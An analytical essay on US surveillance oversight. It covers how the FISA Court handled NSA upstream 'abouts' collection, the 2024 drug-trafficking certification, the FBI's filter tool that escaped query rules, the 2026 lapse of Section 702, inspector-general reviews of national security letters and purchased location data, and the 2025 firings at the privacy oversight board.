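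Other parts of the 2011 remedy had failed. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the NSA had not trained any analysts to work with the separate database, and a technical error between April 2015 and January 2016 may have kept some of the riskiest bundles out of it. The reporter Savage (2017) concluded in *Some newly declass'd FISA Court stuff from the 2011 Bates MCT/702 case* that the NSA had never properly carried out the fix that Bates accepted.

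### Why the NSA stopped

Collyer postponed her decision until January 31, 2017. As that date approached, the NSA still could not answer her questions, and the government asked for an extension to May 26. She granted one only to April 28. On March 30, the government submitted new rules under which the NSA would collect upstream messages only if they were to or from a target. The NSA would also delete most of the upstream data it already held. Collyer approved the new rules on April 26.

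The NSA presented the end of "abouts" collection as its own choice. In NSA (2017), a statement published two days after the ruling, it said it had considered its needs, the limits of its technology, Americans' privacy and "certain difficulties in implementation". Collyer's opinion is partly consistent with that account. She wrote that she was questioning only the NSA's failure to follow the 2011 safeguards, not "abouts" collection under them, so the court never ruled the practice unlawful. But the court's pressure was probably decisive. The government had told Bates in 2011 that it could not get some valuable intelligence any other way, and it gave up the practice only after Collyer had twice put off renewing the program.

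The NSA also gained from the change. Collyer lifted the ban on searching upstream data with Americans' identifiers because the remaining messages all involved a target, like those collected from email providers. Her decision followed reasonably from Bates's ruling, but it also removed the rule that NSA analysts had been breaking.

emptywheel argued that Collyer should have used the outside help Congress had provided for, particularly on the technical problems of upstream collection. The criticism has less force on the search rules, since Collyer relied on a 2015 opinion for which the court had heard from an amicus. On the technology, she was depending on an agency that had not yet finished listing its own systems.

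### Whether the limit lasted

Congress wrote the ban on "abouts" collection into law in 2018 but let the government restart the practice after notifying Congress and allowing time for review, or sooner in an emergency. Congress removed that option in 2024. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2026 that the practice had not resumed.

That finding relies on what the government told the board. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics who objected that the report came from a board with only one member left. A full board might have pressed harder, but it would also have had to rely heavily on the agencies for facts. The 2017 rules add some assurance because they require the NSA to destroy any message it finds that merely mentions a target and to report the collection to the court as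 a violation. The NSA could still resume the practice by accident, because it can report only what it notices. The ban is also part of Section 702, which lapsed in June 2026, so any replacement law would need to include it.

### Yearly renewal as a source of leverage

The collection of messages that mention a surveillance target is the strongest case for the FISA Court as a check on surveillance. The court twice refused to approve the program as it stood, and the government changed the program each time. But regular renewal does not guarantee such changes. The phone records program came up for renewal about every 90 days, and the court kept approving it.

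One difference is that the yearly review of Section 702 covers both the rules and how agencies have followed them. Another is that the judges could reject part of the program without stopping the rest. Bates calculated that the disputed upstream data made up only about 5% of the internet communications the NSA collected under Section 702. The phone program was harder to narrow because the government's legal argument for it depended on having nearly everyone's records.

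The leverage was also slow to take effect. The previous year's certifications remain in force while a judge postpones a decision, so the NSA could continue "abouts" collection for the five months before Bates ruled and for most of Collyer's six-month delay. A postponement puts pressure on the government only because the judge may eventually refuse approval.

Yearly renewal did not help while the judges were unaware of the problem. The court approved Section 702 collection in eight cases before the government corrected its description in 2011. It approved the program again in November 2015, months after the improper searches that the inspector general later found. Both times, the government reported the problem while a renewal was pending, which suggests that the yearly deadline may also encourage disclosure.

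## Drug trafficking, search filters and the lapse of Section 702, 2024 to 2026

The FISA Court was able to press the NSA to stop collecting messages that merely mention a target because the agency needed the court's approval and had broken the court's rules. In April 2024, Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 for two years and extended it to the drug trade and to more companies. The court was in a weaker position to check this expansion because Congress itself had made it.

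The act also created a new use for data the agencies already held. At least one agency's rules must now allow searches to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. The NSA's rules exempt these searches from the usual standard for a query, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted in an opinion of March 18, 2025. In their 2026 report, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board were concerned instead that current vetting might fall short of what Congress wanted for national security.

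Other parts of the act tightened oversight. FBI staff need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for information about an American, unless someone's life or safety is at risk. The Justice Department must audit every search for information about an American afterwards, and the FISA Court must hear from an amicus in each yearly review.

### The drug-trafficking certification

The drug provision took effect in two steps. In September 2024, the court approved changes to the three existing certifications. Agencies could use them to collect information about drug trafficking, but only if the information also concerned a subject those certifications already covered, such as a foreign government or a terrorist group. In December, the government submitted a fourth certification for drugs alone. Its targets did not need a connection to a foreign power, and the government's examples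 included people without one.

On February 20, 2025, the court refused to approve the new certification, though it did not object to the certification's purpose. Congress had authorized the collection of information that "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against the international drug trade, and the court read those words broadly. It also called the government's interest in fighting drug trafficking compelling and deferred to officials on what information would help.

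The problem was information about Americans, for which the law sets a stricter standard. The information must be "necessary to" the country's ability to protect itself. Suppose the NSA targets a courier in Mexico, and his cousin in Texas writes to him about buying cocaine for a party. The message has some relation to the drug trade, but the government hardly needs it to combat international trafficking. An analyst should not search for the cousin's name to find more messages like it.

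The government argued that its rules already contained the stricter standard because they cited the legal definition, and that its staff knew how to apply it. The court replied that the rules neither mentioned the standard expressly nor explained how to meet it. The court had accepted the same omission in the rules for the other certifications, but the new certification could reach "more minor actors in the international drug trade", whose messages were far more likely to include unnecessary information about Americans.

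ODNI (2025), the office of the Director of National Intelligence, said the court refused on "narrow grounds" and mentioned only the necessity standard. The grounds were narrow in that the court did not object to the purpose or the choice of targets. However, in its March opinion the court was also worried about ordinary policing. Under the proposed rules, a senior official had to approve the release of some evidence about Americans' drug offenses, but not evidence of crimes involving the drugs the certification covered. The court suggested closing that gap. It found that its concerns about searches and evidence sharing made the rules unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

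The government revised the rules, and the court approved the certification on April 9, 2025. Only the NSA and the CIA may search the raw data or use it in their work, while the FBI provides technical help. The government's first version already included this limit, so the court did not have to impose it. The NSA and CIA could still pass evidence of Americans' drug offenses to the FBI and other law enforcement agencies, as the court noted in its February ruling.

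### What the court could change

The court's refusal to approve the first version delayed the certification and led to somewhat better rules, with clearer protection for Americans. The court could not stop the government from using Section 702 against drug trafficking, because Congress had expanded the program to cover it and the court found no constitutional bar to that.

The process was also much better than the one that produced the phone records program in 2006. No one argued against the government when the court first accepted that nearly every American's phone records were relevant to terrorism investigations. In the drug case, two amici, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, took part. When the three older certifications came up for renewal in January 2025, the court ordered the amici and the government to address how far the drug provision reached.

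But the court had approved part of the expansion before it understood how the government read the new law. Officials did not explain how broadly they read the drug provision until the case over the fourth certification. In March 2025, the court acknowledged that the grounds for collecting drug information under the older certifications were broader than had been apparent when it approved them in September 2024. It approved their renewal anyway, because every target still had to fit one of the older subjects.

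Section 702 was already an important source of drug intelligence before the court approved the drug certification in April 2025. The board's staff cite March 2025 testimony by the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, that Section 702 was responsible for 90% of the agency's successful interdictions of synthetic drugs. Those successes must have come from the older certifications. The new one made more people eligible as targets.

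The court had even less influence over the wider class of companies. The government sends directives to companies after the court has approved the certifications, and a judge may never examine whether a particular company belongs to the class unless that company objects. According to the board's staff, the government said it had applied the new definition sparingly, as it had promised Congress. The government may be keeping that promise, but the evidence comes from the government itself, and the law allows more than officials say they are doing.

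### The FBI's filter function

While Congress was debating how the FBI should search surveillance data for Americans, FBI staff were running such searches with a tool that bypassed the rules. The tool was an "advanced filter function" in the FBI's main system for storing surveillance data. A user could choose a case number or a target's account, see a list of the "participants" who had communicated with the target, and open any participant's messages.

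Suppose a foreign target had exchanged messages with 40 people, six of them Americans. An FBI agent could use the filter to select one of the six and read that person's messages with the target. If the agent had typed the American's email address into an ordinary search box, the rules would have required a written reason, usually approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and a record that the search was about an American. Using the filter did not trigger these steps because it looked like sorting results already on the screen. Without the usual records, the FBI did not count the searches and auditors could not check them.

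By September 2024, the government was examining whether the filter ran searches, and the court ordered it to report back. On February 7, 2025, the Justice Department's National Security Division, which reviews the FBI's compliance, reported that it did. Each time a user selected a participant, the system ran a new query of the raw data, using that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting earlier results. The division could not tell which past searches had met the standard because it did not have the historical data. It was still working with the FBI to find out what records existed.

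The FBI switched the tool off at the division's direction. A letter dated March 10 informed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which ruled on that year's renewal on March 18. The court dealt with the matter in less than a page of its opinion and did not estimate how many searches had taken place. It noted the FBI's promise to notify the court before using the tool again and to explain how it would follow the rules.

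The same opinion described other failures that came from the agencies' software:

- An error in an FBI update in November 2020 had stopped the automatic deletion of some emails and chats. The FBI kept about 72.4 million items too long, from Section 702 and other surveillance under the same act. Staff opened 130,514 of them after the deletion date.
- An NSA system let analysts search Section 702 data with identifiers the agency was using for surveillance under a presidential order, without confirming that the searches met the Section 702 standard. After a review by the Justice Department and ODNI, the government said they were lawful in practice. The court was not convinced and demanded more information.
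- The NSA's move to a new reporting system raised the number of late notices about targets who might be Americans or in the United States from 63 in one three-month period to 889 in the next.

The court concluded that, on balance, the agencies were likely to follow the rules, and renewed the certifications. That judgment was defensible for the program as a whole, since the FBI had fixed or was fixing several of the problems. But the filter was a different kind of failure from an agent's careless search, because it removed the evidence that the court and the auditors would have used to find such searches.

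The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board considered the added risk to privacy "likely to have been minimal". They reasoned that, except in rare cases, the agent could already have read most of the filtered messages in the results of a first, broader search. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants tighter limits on Section 702, stresses that abuses would have gone unseen.

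The staff have a good argument that filtering a target's messages by participant would usually have revealed little new to an agent who had properly opened them. But the rules on searches for Americans protect against more than the exposure of data. As the court explained in its March opinion, such a search usually reflects an interest in one particular American, who was never a lawful target, and it intrudes further on that person's privacy. An agent who selects a journalist or a former spouse from a list of contacts has singled that person out, even if the messages were already available. The staff's reasoning covers how the tool worked, but only records of its use could show whether agents misused it.

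### What the FBI's search counts can show

The FBI's reported searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025. The board's staff highlight the 87% drop from 2023 to 2025, which doesn't show the increase in the final year.

The staff attribute most of the decline to the 2024 act and the FBI's own reforms. They also report that the government had identified less welcome causes, including paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment for mistakes. If these lead agents to avoid useful searches, a lower count could mean weaker security as well as better privacy.

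The filter makes the trend harder to interpret. It was available until early 2025, so the totals for 2023 and 2024 leave out an unknown number of searches. After the FBI switched it off, an agent who wanted to isolate one American's messages had to run an ordinary search, which the system would count. Some of the increase in 2025 may therefore be activity that previously went uncounted. It may equally be new activity, and there is no way to tell from the published totals.

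Counts of ordinary searches also contain errors, although these can at least be measured. In a quarterly report of December 2024, the government listed 2,275 FBI searches for Americans, along with 56 that staff had wrongly recorded as not involving an American. In 261 cases, staff had either made the opposite mistake or deliberately mislabeled a search while testing systems. The court told the FBI that its records still needed to be more accurate. A search wrongly marked as foreign may escape both the count and the requirement for approval.

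Searches that the FBI calls sensitive rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. These searches use terms connected with political, media or religious organizations, or with prominent people in them. The increase deserves investigation, but it does not prove abuse. An agent might search for a politician's name to find out whether foreign hackers had broken into her email, or to look into her lawful political contacts. An auditor has to read the reasons for the searches to know which purpose the agent had.

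The evidence on compliance is more encouraging. The Justice Department reviewed 17 FBI field divisions and found that 171 of 19,364 searches, or 0.9%, did not meet the standard, compared with 4.2% in the reviews the court summarized in April 2024. One division did much worse, with 46 of 396 searches failing. The department also audited searches for Americans under the new act, and only 31 of the 4,732 it had reported to the court by mid-March 2025 broke the standard. The board's lower compliance figure of 98.5% covers the querying procedures more generally, not just this standard.

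In October 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be conducting improper searches for Americans on a wide scale. The FISA Court had said in March that the FBI seemed to be improving, and the board's staff agreed with both in 2026. These three assessments are not fully independent, because the inspector general based that conclusion on oversight reports by the FBI and the National Security Division, and the court and the staff also relied on the department's audits.

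The audits are good evidence that agents have become more careful with searches that the system records. There is no such evidence for searches made with the filter, which a compliance rate of 98.5% or even 100% would have left out. The inspector general's finding can still be right despite the discovery of the filter, since it concerns how agents conducted known searches, not what the FBI counted as a search.

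### The secret opinion of March 2026

The problem with filters persisted a year later. On March 17, 2026, the FISA Court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year and issued an opinion that remains secret. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a longtime member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, read the opinion and told colleagues in a letter on April 13 that the court had found "major compliance problems" (Wyden, 2026). In a second letter on June 3, he described "serious abuses" that affected Americans' rights and directed senators to a classified account of them (Wyden, 2026).

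According to a *New York Times* account relayed by The American Prospect (2026), the administration told Congress in talking points that the FISA court had told intelligence agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" so that searches for Americans would follow the rules. VPNLab's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarizes *WIRED* reporting, says the filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records. Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes renewal without reforms, says the government kept no audit trail, so the full facts may never be known.

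These accounts are secondhand, and most of the people quoted in them want to change the law. They do not establish how many Americans the searches affected or whether analysts acted in bad faith. But they all describe filters that allowed searches to bypass the usual controls, the same problem the Justice Department had found at the FBI in 2025. If the accounts are accurate, switching off one tool did not solve the problem. The court did go further than it had the year before by ordering changes to the tools themselves.

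The court's approval did not depend on publication, and others have struggled to get the opinion released. The law requires the government to publish significant FISA Court opinions, with redactions, within 180 days. In 2025 it published the February refusal on the 180th day and the March opinion on the 178th, according to release dates from ODNI (2025). The deadline for the 2026 opinion was September 13. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported on September 24 that the government had still not released it.

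Senators had already tried to get the classified surveillance opinion released sooner. In April, Wyden reached a deal with the leaders of the Intelligence Committee before the House passed a short extension of Section 702, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The committee's chair and vice chair, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, then wrote to the Director of National Intelligence and the acting Attorney General that they expected publication within 15 days. Their letter is reproduced in the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. The administration ignored the letter, according to a later statement by Wyden's office.

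In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff called the continued secrecy illegal and demanded an explanation by November 6. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the opinion on November 24, after ODNI failed to answer its request under the Freedom of Information Act. The opinion was still secret when EPIC announced the suit the next day, more than ten weeks after the deadline for its release.

The 2025 releases show that the government can publish the court's main findings while blacking out parts of an opinion where needed to protect intelligence methods. The delay matters because the officials who control publication also lead the agencies whose conduct the court examined. Members of Congress can read the classified text, but they cannot tell voters or outside experts what it contains.

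### Why the law lapsed and collection continued

Section 702 lapsed for the first time in its history on June 12, 2026, when the short extension ran out before Congress could agree on a longer one. A last attempt at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). The House vote coincided with a dispute over who should serve as acting intelligence chief, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse*.

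A transition clause kept existing authorizations in force, so the court's approval in March let the agencies continue collection for about nine months after the law lapsed. Companies still had to hand over messages. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that some lawmakers feared companies would challenge the program in court and stop cooperating in the meantime, although advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

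This weakened the pressure that an expiry date puts on Congress. In 2015, lawmakers who wanted to keep collecting phone records had to act because the government would otherwise have lost Section 215. In 2026, neither supporters nor opponents of reform faced an immediate end to collection if they refused to compromise. The clause reasonably aims to prevent a sudden loss of intelligence when Congress is late to renew the law, but it also lets a program continue after its statute expires, under an approval whose reasons the public cannot read.

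Congress had not renewed Section 702 by late November. EPIC described growing pressure to restore it before the session ended, and Sledge reported that establishment Democrats wanted to act before the new Congress took office. The current authorizations end in March 2027. The Congressional Research Service explains that unless lawmakers pass a replacement before then, the electronic surveillance that Section 702 covered will fall under Title I of the surveillance act, which requires a court order for each target.

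## Inspectors general on FBI national security letters and purchased location data

Some surveillance does not need the FISA Court's approval. The FBI can demand customer records through national security letters without going to a judge, and several agencies buy phone location data from private companies. Inspectors general gave both practices their closest scrutiny.

### How the Patriot Act loosened the rules on FBI letters

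A national security letter is an FBI demand for customer records in a terrorism or espionage investigation. The FBI sends these letters to phone companies, internet providers, banks and credit agencies. It can use them to get lists of calls, account details and financial records, but not the contents of calls or messages. An FBI official signs the letter, and the recipient usually cannot tell the customer about it.

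Until 2001, the FBI generally needed specific facts suggesting that a customer was a foreign power or its agent before it could request the customer's records with a national security letter. The Patriot Act dropped that requirement, as it did for business records under Section 215, and the records now only had to be relevant to a national security investigation. It also let the heads of the FBI's 56 field offices sign the letters, a power that had mostly belonged to senior officials at headquarters. Agents could now request the records of people nobody suspected, such as everyone who had phoned a suspect.

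Congress made these changes openly, and no inspector general could have blocked them. But when Congress renewed the act in 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to review the FBI's use of the letters in two periods, as Fine explained in *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Orders* (2008).

### The sample of FBI files

In 2000, the last full year before the Patriot Act, the FBI made about 8,500 requests for records through national security letters. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use* (2016), a less redacted edition of Fine's first report from March 2007, lists about 39,000 requests in 2003, 56,000 in 2004 and 47,000 in 2005. A single letter can contain many requests. In one 2004 investigation, the FBI used nine letters to request information on 11,100 phone numbers.

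Even these totals were too low. Fine's staff compared a sample of case files with the FBI's central database and found 22% more requests in the files than in the database. The FBI used that database to report to Congress, so lawmakers received incomplete counts of how often the FBI used a power they had recently widened.

The sample consisted of 77 investigative files from four field offices, containing 293 letters. Solomon and Gellman (2007) reported in *Frequent Errors In FBI's Secret Records Requests* that Fine's staff found 22 possible breaches of the rules in those letters, some of them potentially illegal. The breaches were spread over 17 files, or 22% of the sample, and the FBI had not identified or reported any of them. Over the same three years, the FBI as a whole had identified only 26 possible violations.

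Some of the violations involved information the FBI could not legally collect, or people who were not properly under investigation, according to FAS's *FBI Committed Numerous Violations in Info Requests*. Fine called some of the misuse serious but found no criminal misconduct.

The 22% figure came from only four offices, so it might not have represented the whole FBI. To check, the FBI reviewed a much larger sample from all its field offices. It found possible violations in about 9% of the letters, Fine reported, compared with 7.5% in the inspector general's sample. If anything, the smaller sample had understated how common the problem was.

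Fine's second report, in March 2008, covered letters from 2006. JURIST's *FBI national security letters review report [US DOJ]* (2008) accurately summarized its finding as continued misuse. But the FBI had sent those letters before the first report came out, so the misuse is not evidence that the FBI ignored the criticism. Fine saw significant progress in the FBI's response but thought it was too early to judge whether the new controls would work.

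His staff also found that in 2006, the FISA Court twice refused an FBI request for records under Section 215 because it was concerned that the investigation rested on activity protected by the First Amendment. The FBI then used national security letters in the same investigation, relying on the same facts, although the law on the letters contains a similar First Amendment restriction. Because the letters required no judge's approval, the court's refusal had little practical effect, and the court had no role in checking what the FBI did next.

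### Exigent letters

The first review also uncovered a way of getting phone records that bypassed even the loosened rules. Between 2003 and 2006, a unit at FBI headquarters sent phone companies so-called exigent letters. *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests* (Fine, 2007) reports more than 700 of these letters, covering about 3,000 phone numbers. The FBI's general counsel discussed the practice before a House subcommittee in *FBI's use of Exigent Letters* (Caproni, 2010).

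In a typical letter, the FBI cited urgent circumstances and said it had already asked prosecutors for a subpoena. Often there was no emergency, and nobody had requested a subpoena. Phone companies may volunteer records in a real emergency, but a false claim of one gave the FBI no legal right to them. The officials who signed the letters also lacked the authority to sign national security letters.

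In January 2010, Fine published a third report, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2010). The report found that three phone companies had placed employees in the unit's offices, which made requests very easy. FBI staff asked for records by email, by phone, in person, and on post-it notes and other scraps of paper. In one leak investigation, they obtained the phone records of reporters for *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* without the Attorney General's approval, which department rules required. In 2006, the FBI issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to justify obtaining records it already had.

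Two of the companies had alerted the FBI to activity on selected "hot numbers" without any legal process. The head of the FBI's counterterrorism division had not heard of this service as late as April 2007, and the general counsel said she had not known of it either. FBI agents had also given the FISA Court sworn statements attributing phone records to national security letters when the FBI had obtained them through exigent letters or other informal requests. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no evidence that any responsible FBI official or lawyer knew of these errors before its investigation.

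The false statements show a limit on how well the court can check surveillance. A judge reading one would have had no reason to doubt where the records came from, and the FBI's lawyers could not correct an error they had not noticed. The inspector general found the mistake by tracing the records to their source, which the court does not ordinarily do.

### The FBI's reforms and the law that remains

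The Attorney General praised Fine's work and said he would not tolerate a repeat of the mistakes, according to beSpacific's *DOJ OIG Report Documents FBI Underreporting Use of National Security Letter*. In its *Response to DOJ Inspector General’s Report* (2007), the FBI called the letters indispensable and welcomed Fine's agreement that they were valuable. It accepted that its controls had failed but wanted to keep the power.

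The FBI banned exigent letters in March 2007. It then built a computer system to prepare and count national security letters, required a lawyer to review each one and set up a compliance office. The Justice Department began inspecting field offices. In August 2014, the inspector general reported that the FBI and the department had fully carried out 31 of the 41 recommendations from the three reviews. That is a good record, though some of the work was unfinished seven years after the first report.

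These reforms mainly changed how the FBI uses the letters. The FBI still does not need a judge's approval to issue one, or facts suggesting that the customer is a foreign agent. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires each letter to identify a specific person, account or similar search term, which rules out using letters for a bulk program like the NSA's. Recipients can also challenge a letter in court, but the customer normally cannot because they never learn of it.

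Fine's 2010 report described another problem that his recommendations could not fix. That January, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, accepted an FBI argument that companies could voluntarily hand over certain phone records without legal process or an emergency. An inspector general can find that an agency broke the law but cannot overrule government lawyers who interpret the law more permissively. The FBI said it did not plan to rely on the argument, but Fine warned that it might change its mind and urged Congress to consider the issue.

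### How buying location data avoids a warrant

Many phone apps and advertising networks record where a phone has been. Data brokers collect and sell these records, and other companies turn them into search tools for the police. An investigator using a tool such as Webloc can see which phones were in a given area at a given time. Webloc uses advertising data to monitor hundreds of millions of people, according to Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026). The records may not include a name, but a phone that is at one house every night and one office every weekday is usually easy to link to its owner.

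If the government demanded the same history from a phone company, it would normally need a warrant. The Supreme Court decided in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. In June 2026, it extended that protection to a few hours of location data held by Google (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). In both cases, police had compelled a company to hand over the records. Data brokers sell such records willingly, so an agency can get them without going to court. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act's limits on phone companies do not apply to most brokers.

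The Supreme Court had never ruled on such purchases when ABC News' *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (2026) appeared, three days before the Google decision. That decision strengthens the case against the purchases because the justices recognized a reasonable expectation of privacy in "records about his cell phone's location" (quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States*, 2026). Such records reveal just as much about people's movements when the government buys them as when it demands them. But the justices also wrote of police who "demand" information, so the government can still argue that a purchase is different. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told the Senate in 2026 that the bureau's purchases were consistent with the Constitution.

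### The 2023 Homeland Security report

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had access to purchased location data from December 2018, according to DHS (2024). In October 2020, four senators asked the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, to investigate. His report came out in September 2023, nearly three years later, and also covered Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service.

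The DHS Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the three agencies had broken the E-Government Act of 2002 by buying the data without an approved privacy impact assessment, a public account of how a system handles personal information. They also had not followed the department's privacy policies or developed adequate policies of their own. Employees shared accounts and passwords, which made it hard to tell who had run a search. Supervisors did not review the logs for signs of abuse, and one employee had used the data to track coworkers. Wyden and other members of Congress recounted these failures in a letter to Cuffari (Wyden, 2026).

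According to the letter, ICE officials had justified skipping the privacy rules by claiming that the data was "anonymized" and therefore did not count as personal information. That argument is weak because the tool's purpose is to follow individual phones.

Cuffari recommended that ICE stop using the data until it had an approved privacy assessment. ICE refused, telling him that the data produced useful leads, but a spokesperson later told FedScoop that it no longer used such data. The Secret Service had made no new requests since December 2022. CBP stopped using the data in September 2023, the month of the report. The law was meant to make agencies consider privacy before they bought a system, but CBP published its privacy assessment in August 2024, almost a year after it had stopped using the data.

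CBP's assessment also included an assurance that people had consented to the sale of their location data. Wyden called this false in his letter. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission finalized an order against Venntel, a broker that had supplied both CBP and ICE, after finding that it sold location data without consumers' consent. The inspector general had mainly reviewed the agencies' conduct, but whether the data could legally be sold depended on the conduct of a company he did not oversee.

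### ICE starts buying again

ICE soon returned to the market. In 2025, it gave the surveillance company Penlink a no-bid contract that included licenses for Webloc, according to press reports cited in Wyden's letter. MediaPost's *Senators Probe DHS 'Surveillance Technology'* reported that in January 2026, ICE asked companies about advertising data and location services that could support its investigations. Wyden's staff had arranged a briefing on the Webloc purchase for February 10, but ICE canceled it the day before without explanation.

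On March 3, Wyden and 71 other members of Congress asked Cuffari for a second investigation. They wanted to know whether ICE was buying illegally obtained data, whether it had used the data on people who protested against or monitored its operations, and whether anyone was now auditing employees' access. It is not clear whether Cuffari opened one.

One of the inspector general's 2023 recommendations was a single department-wide policy on commercial location data. Almost three years later, on September 9, 2026, that recommendation was still open, according to *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open* (2026). The department may have other safeguards, but it had not satisfied the inspector general on this one. In the meantime, ICE had stopped buying the data and then started again.

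In October, the department announced plans for another no-bid contract with Penlink, for software to search wiretaps, call records, emails and financial records together. Wriston and Barragán (2026), in *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search*, note that the announcement does not specify whether the software will use Webloc data. The plans require the system to log every use of its AI assistant. Those logs would help an auditor, but the 2023 review found that supervisors had failed to check the logs they already had.

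### Evidence from the files

The inspectors general who reviewed the FBI and Homeland Security had access to internal records, so they could compare what each agency claimed with what its staff had done. They examined a limited number of offices, files or contracts closely. They published numbered recommendations to named officials and kept a public list of which ones each agency had carried out. According to that list, Homeland Security still has not satisfied the recommendation for a department-wide policy.

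Fine's staff read the letters and compared them with the rules, so they did not need the FBI to notice its own mistakes. This was an important advantage over the FISA Court, which relies on government reports. The 2025 report on FBI queries lacked this advantage because it relied on the government's own audits.

Checking a random sample of files, such as 77 of them, works less well when staff leave few records, because an auditor cannot sample conversations or post-it notes that nobody kept. Fine's office needed a separate investigation, published almost three years after the first report, to establish the extent of the informal requests.

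Inspectors general are also slow to discover an expansion of surveillance. Exigent letters had been in use for about three years before Congress ordered the first review, and CBP had been using location data for almost two years when the senators wrote to Cuffari. In both cases, lawmakers prompted the investigation. An inspector general can start one independently, but oversees a whole department and may not know which new practice deserves attention.

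### Why a recommendation may not hold

The FBI stopped using exigent letters because its leaders agreed to, under heavy pressure from Congress. The House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on Fine's first report on March 20, 2007, 11 days after he published it, and he testified in the Senate the next day. The letters were also very hard to defend once the public knew about them. Homeland Security's purchases of location data had more support inside the agencies, and ICE could lawfully reject the recommendation to stop. An inspector general can publicly criticize a refusal but has no power to cancel a contract or block access to a database.

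The agencies could also have easily fixed the main legal problem Cuffari found without ending the purchases. He found that they lacked privacy assessments, not that they needed warrants. Once an agency completes the assessments, that objection no longer applies, and the agency can buy data on as many people as its budget allows. The finding mattered because the public at least learns from a privacy assessment that a program exists. But Cuffari treated the expansion mainly as a compliance failure, much as Judge Walton had done with the NSA's phone records in 2009.

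Direct pressure from lawmakers worked faster at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). At a congressional hearing in May 2026, its director acknowledged that the agency had been buying phone location data. Two members of Congress then learned that it had run more than 300 searches without a warrant in Webloc, a location data tool. They said that in one arson case a prosecutor and a judge had raised concerns, and the agency had to get a court order for cell tower records instead. By late June, ATF had canceled its Webloc contract. It described its use of Webloc as a pilot and said the tool did not meet its needs, so pressure from lawmakers may not have been the only reason for the cancellation. The decision did not bind any other agency, and ABC News reported that the FBI and Homeland Security were still buying location data.

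Regular disclosure would let an inspector general see new purchases without waiting for a journalist or senator to discover them. In September 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the commercial data that intelligence agencies acquire, including how much sensitive data they buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement. Stopping the purchases would still take a court ruling, a new law or a decision by the agency's own leaders.

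## The 2025 dismissals at the privacy board and among inspectors general

Neither the privacy board nor an inspector general can order an agency to stop a program, so their influence depends on what they can find out and publish. In January 2025, President Trump fired three of the board's four members and at least 17 inspectors general. Judges found both sets of dismissals unlawful, but neither ruling put anyone back in office for more than six weeks.

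### How the board lost its quorum

On January 21, 2025, White House personnel official Trent Morse emailed the board's three Democratic members and asked them to resign within two days. They were the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, and two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. Morse gave no reason. LeBlanc and Felten kept working until January 27, when they lost access to their email and Morse told them that their positions had ended four days earlier. LeBlanc asked for the official document removing him, and Morse replied that his email was the presidential action. Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described these events in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), his ruling on LeBlanc and Felten's lawsuit.

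Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only member left. The fifth seat was already vacant, so the board was two members short of a quorum.

Franklin would have had to leave on January 29 anyway. LeBlanc, Felten and Williams would still have made a quorum, so firing either LeBlanc or Felten was enough to break it. LeBlanc's term ran until January 2028. Felten's was about to expire, but the law allowed him to stay for up to another year if the Senate had not confirmed a successor. Without the dismissals, the board could therefore have kept its quorum until January 2026, when it would have needed a new member.

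### What one member and the staff can do

The board's sub-quorum policy, which sets its rules for operating without a quorum, dates from October 2024, three months before the dismissals. Without a quorum, nobody can issue advice or a report in the board's name, submit the twice-yearly report the law requires, or ask the Attorney General for a subpoena. The board also cannot open or close projects, according to the news site The Record.

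The staff can continue projects that a quorum approved and publish the results as staff reports. The remaining members can restrict this work if they agree unanimously. As the only member left, Williams controls what the staff may work on and publish.

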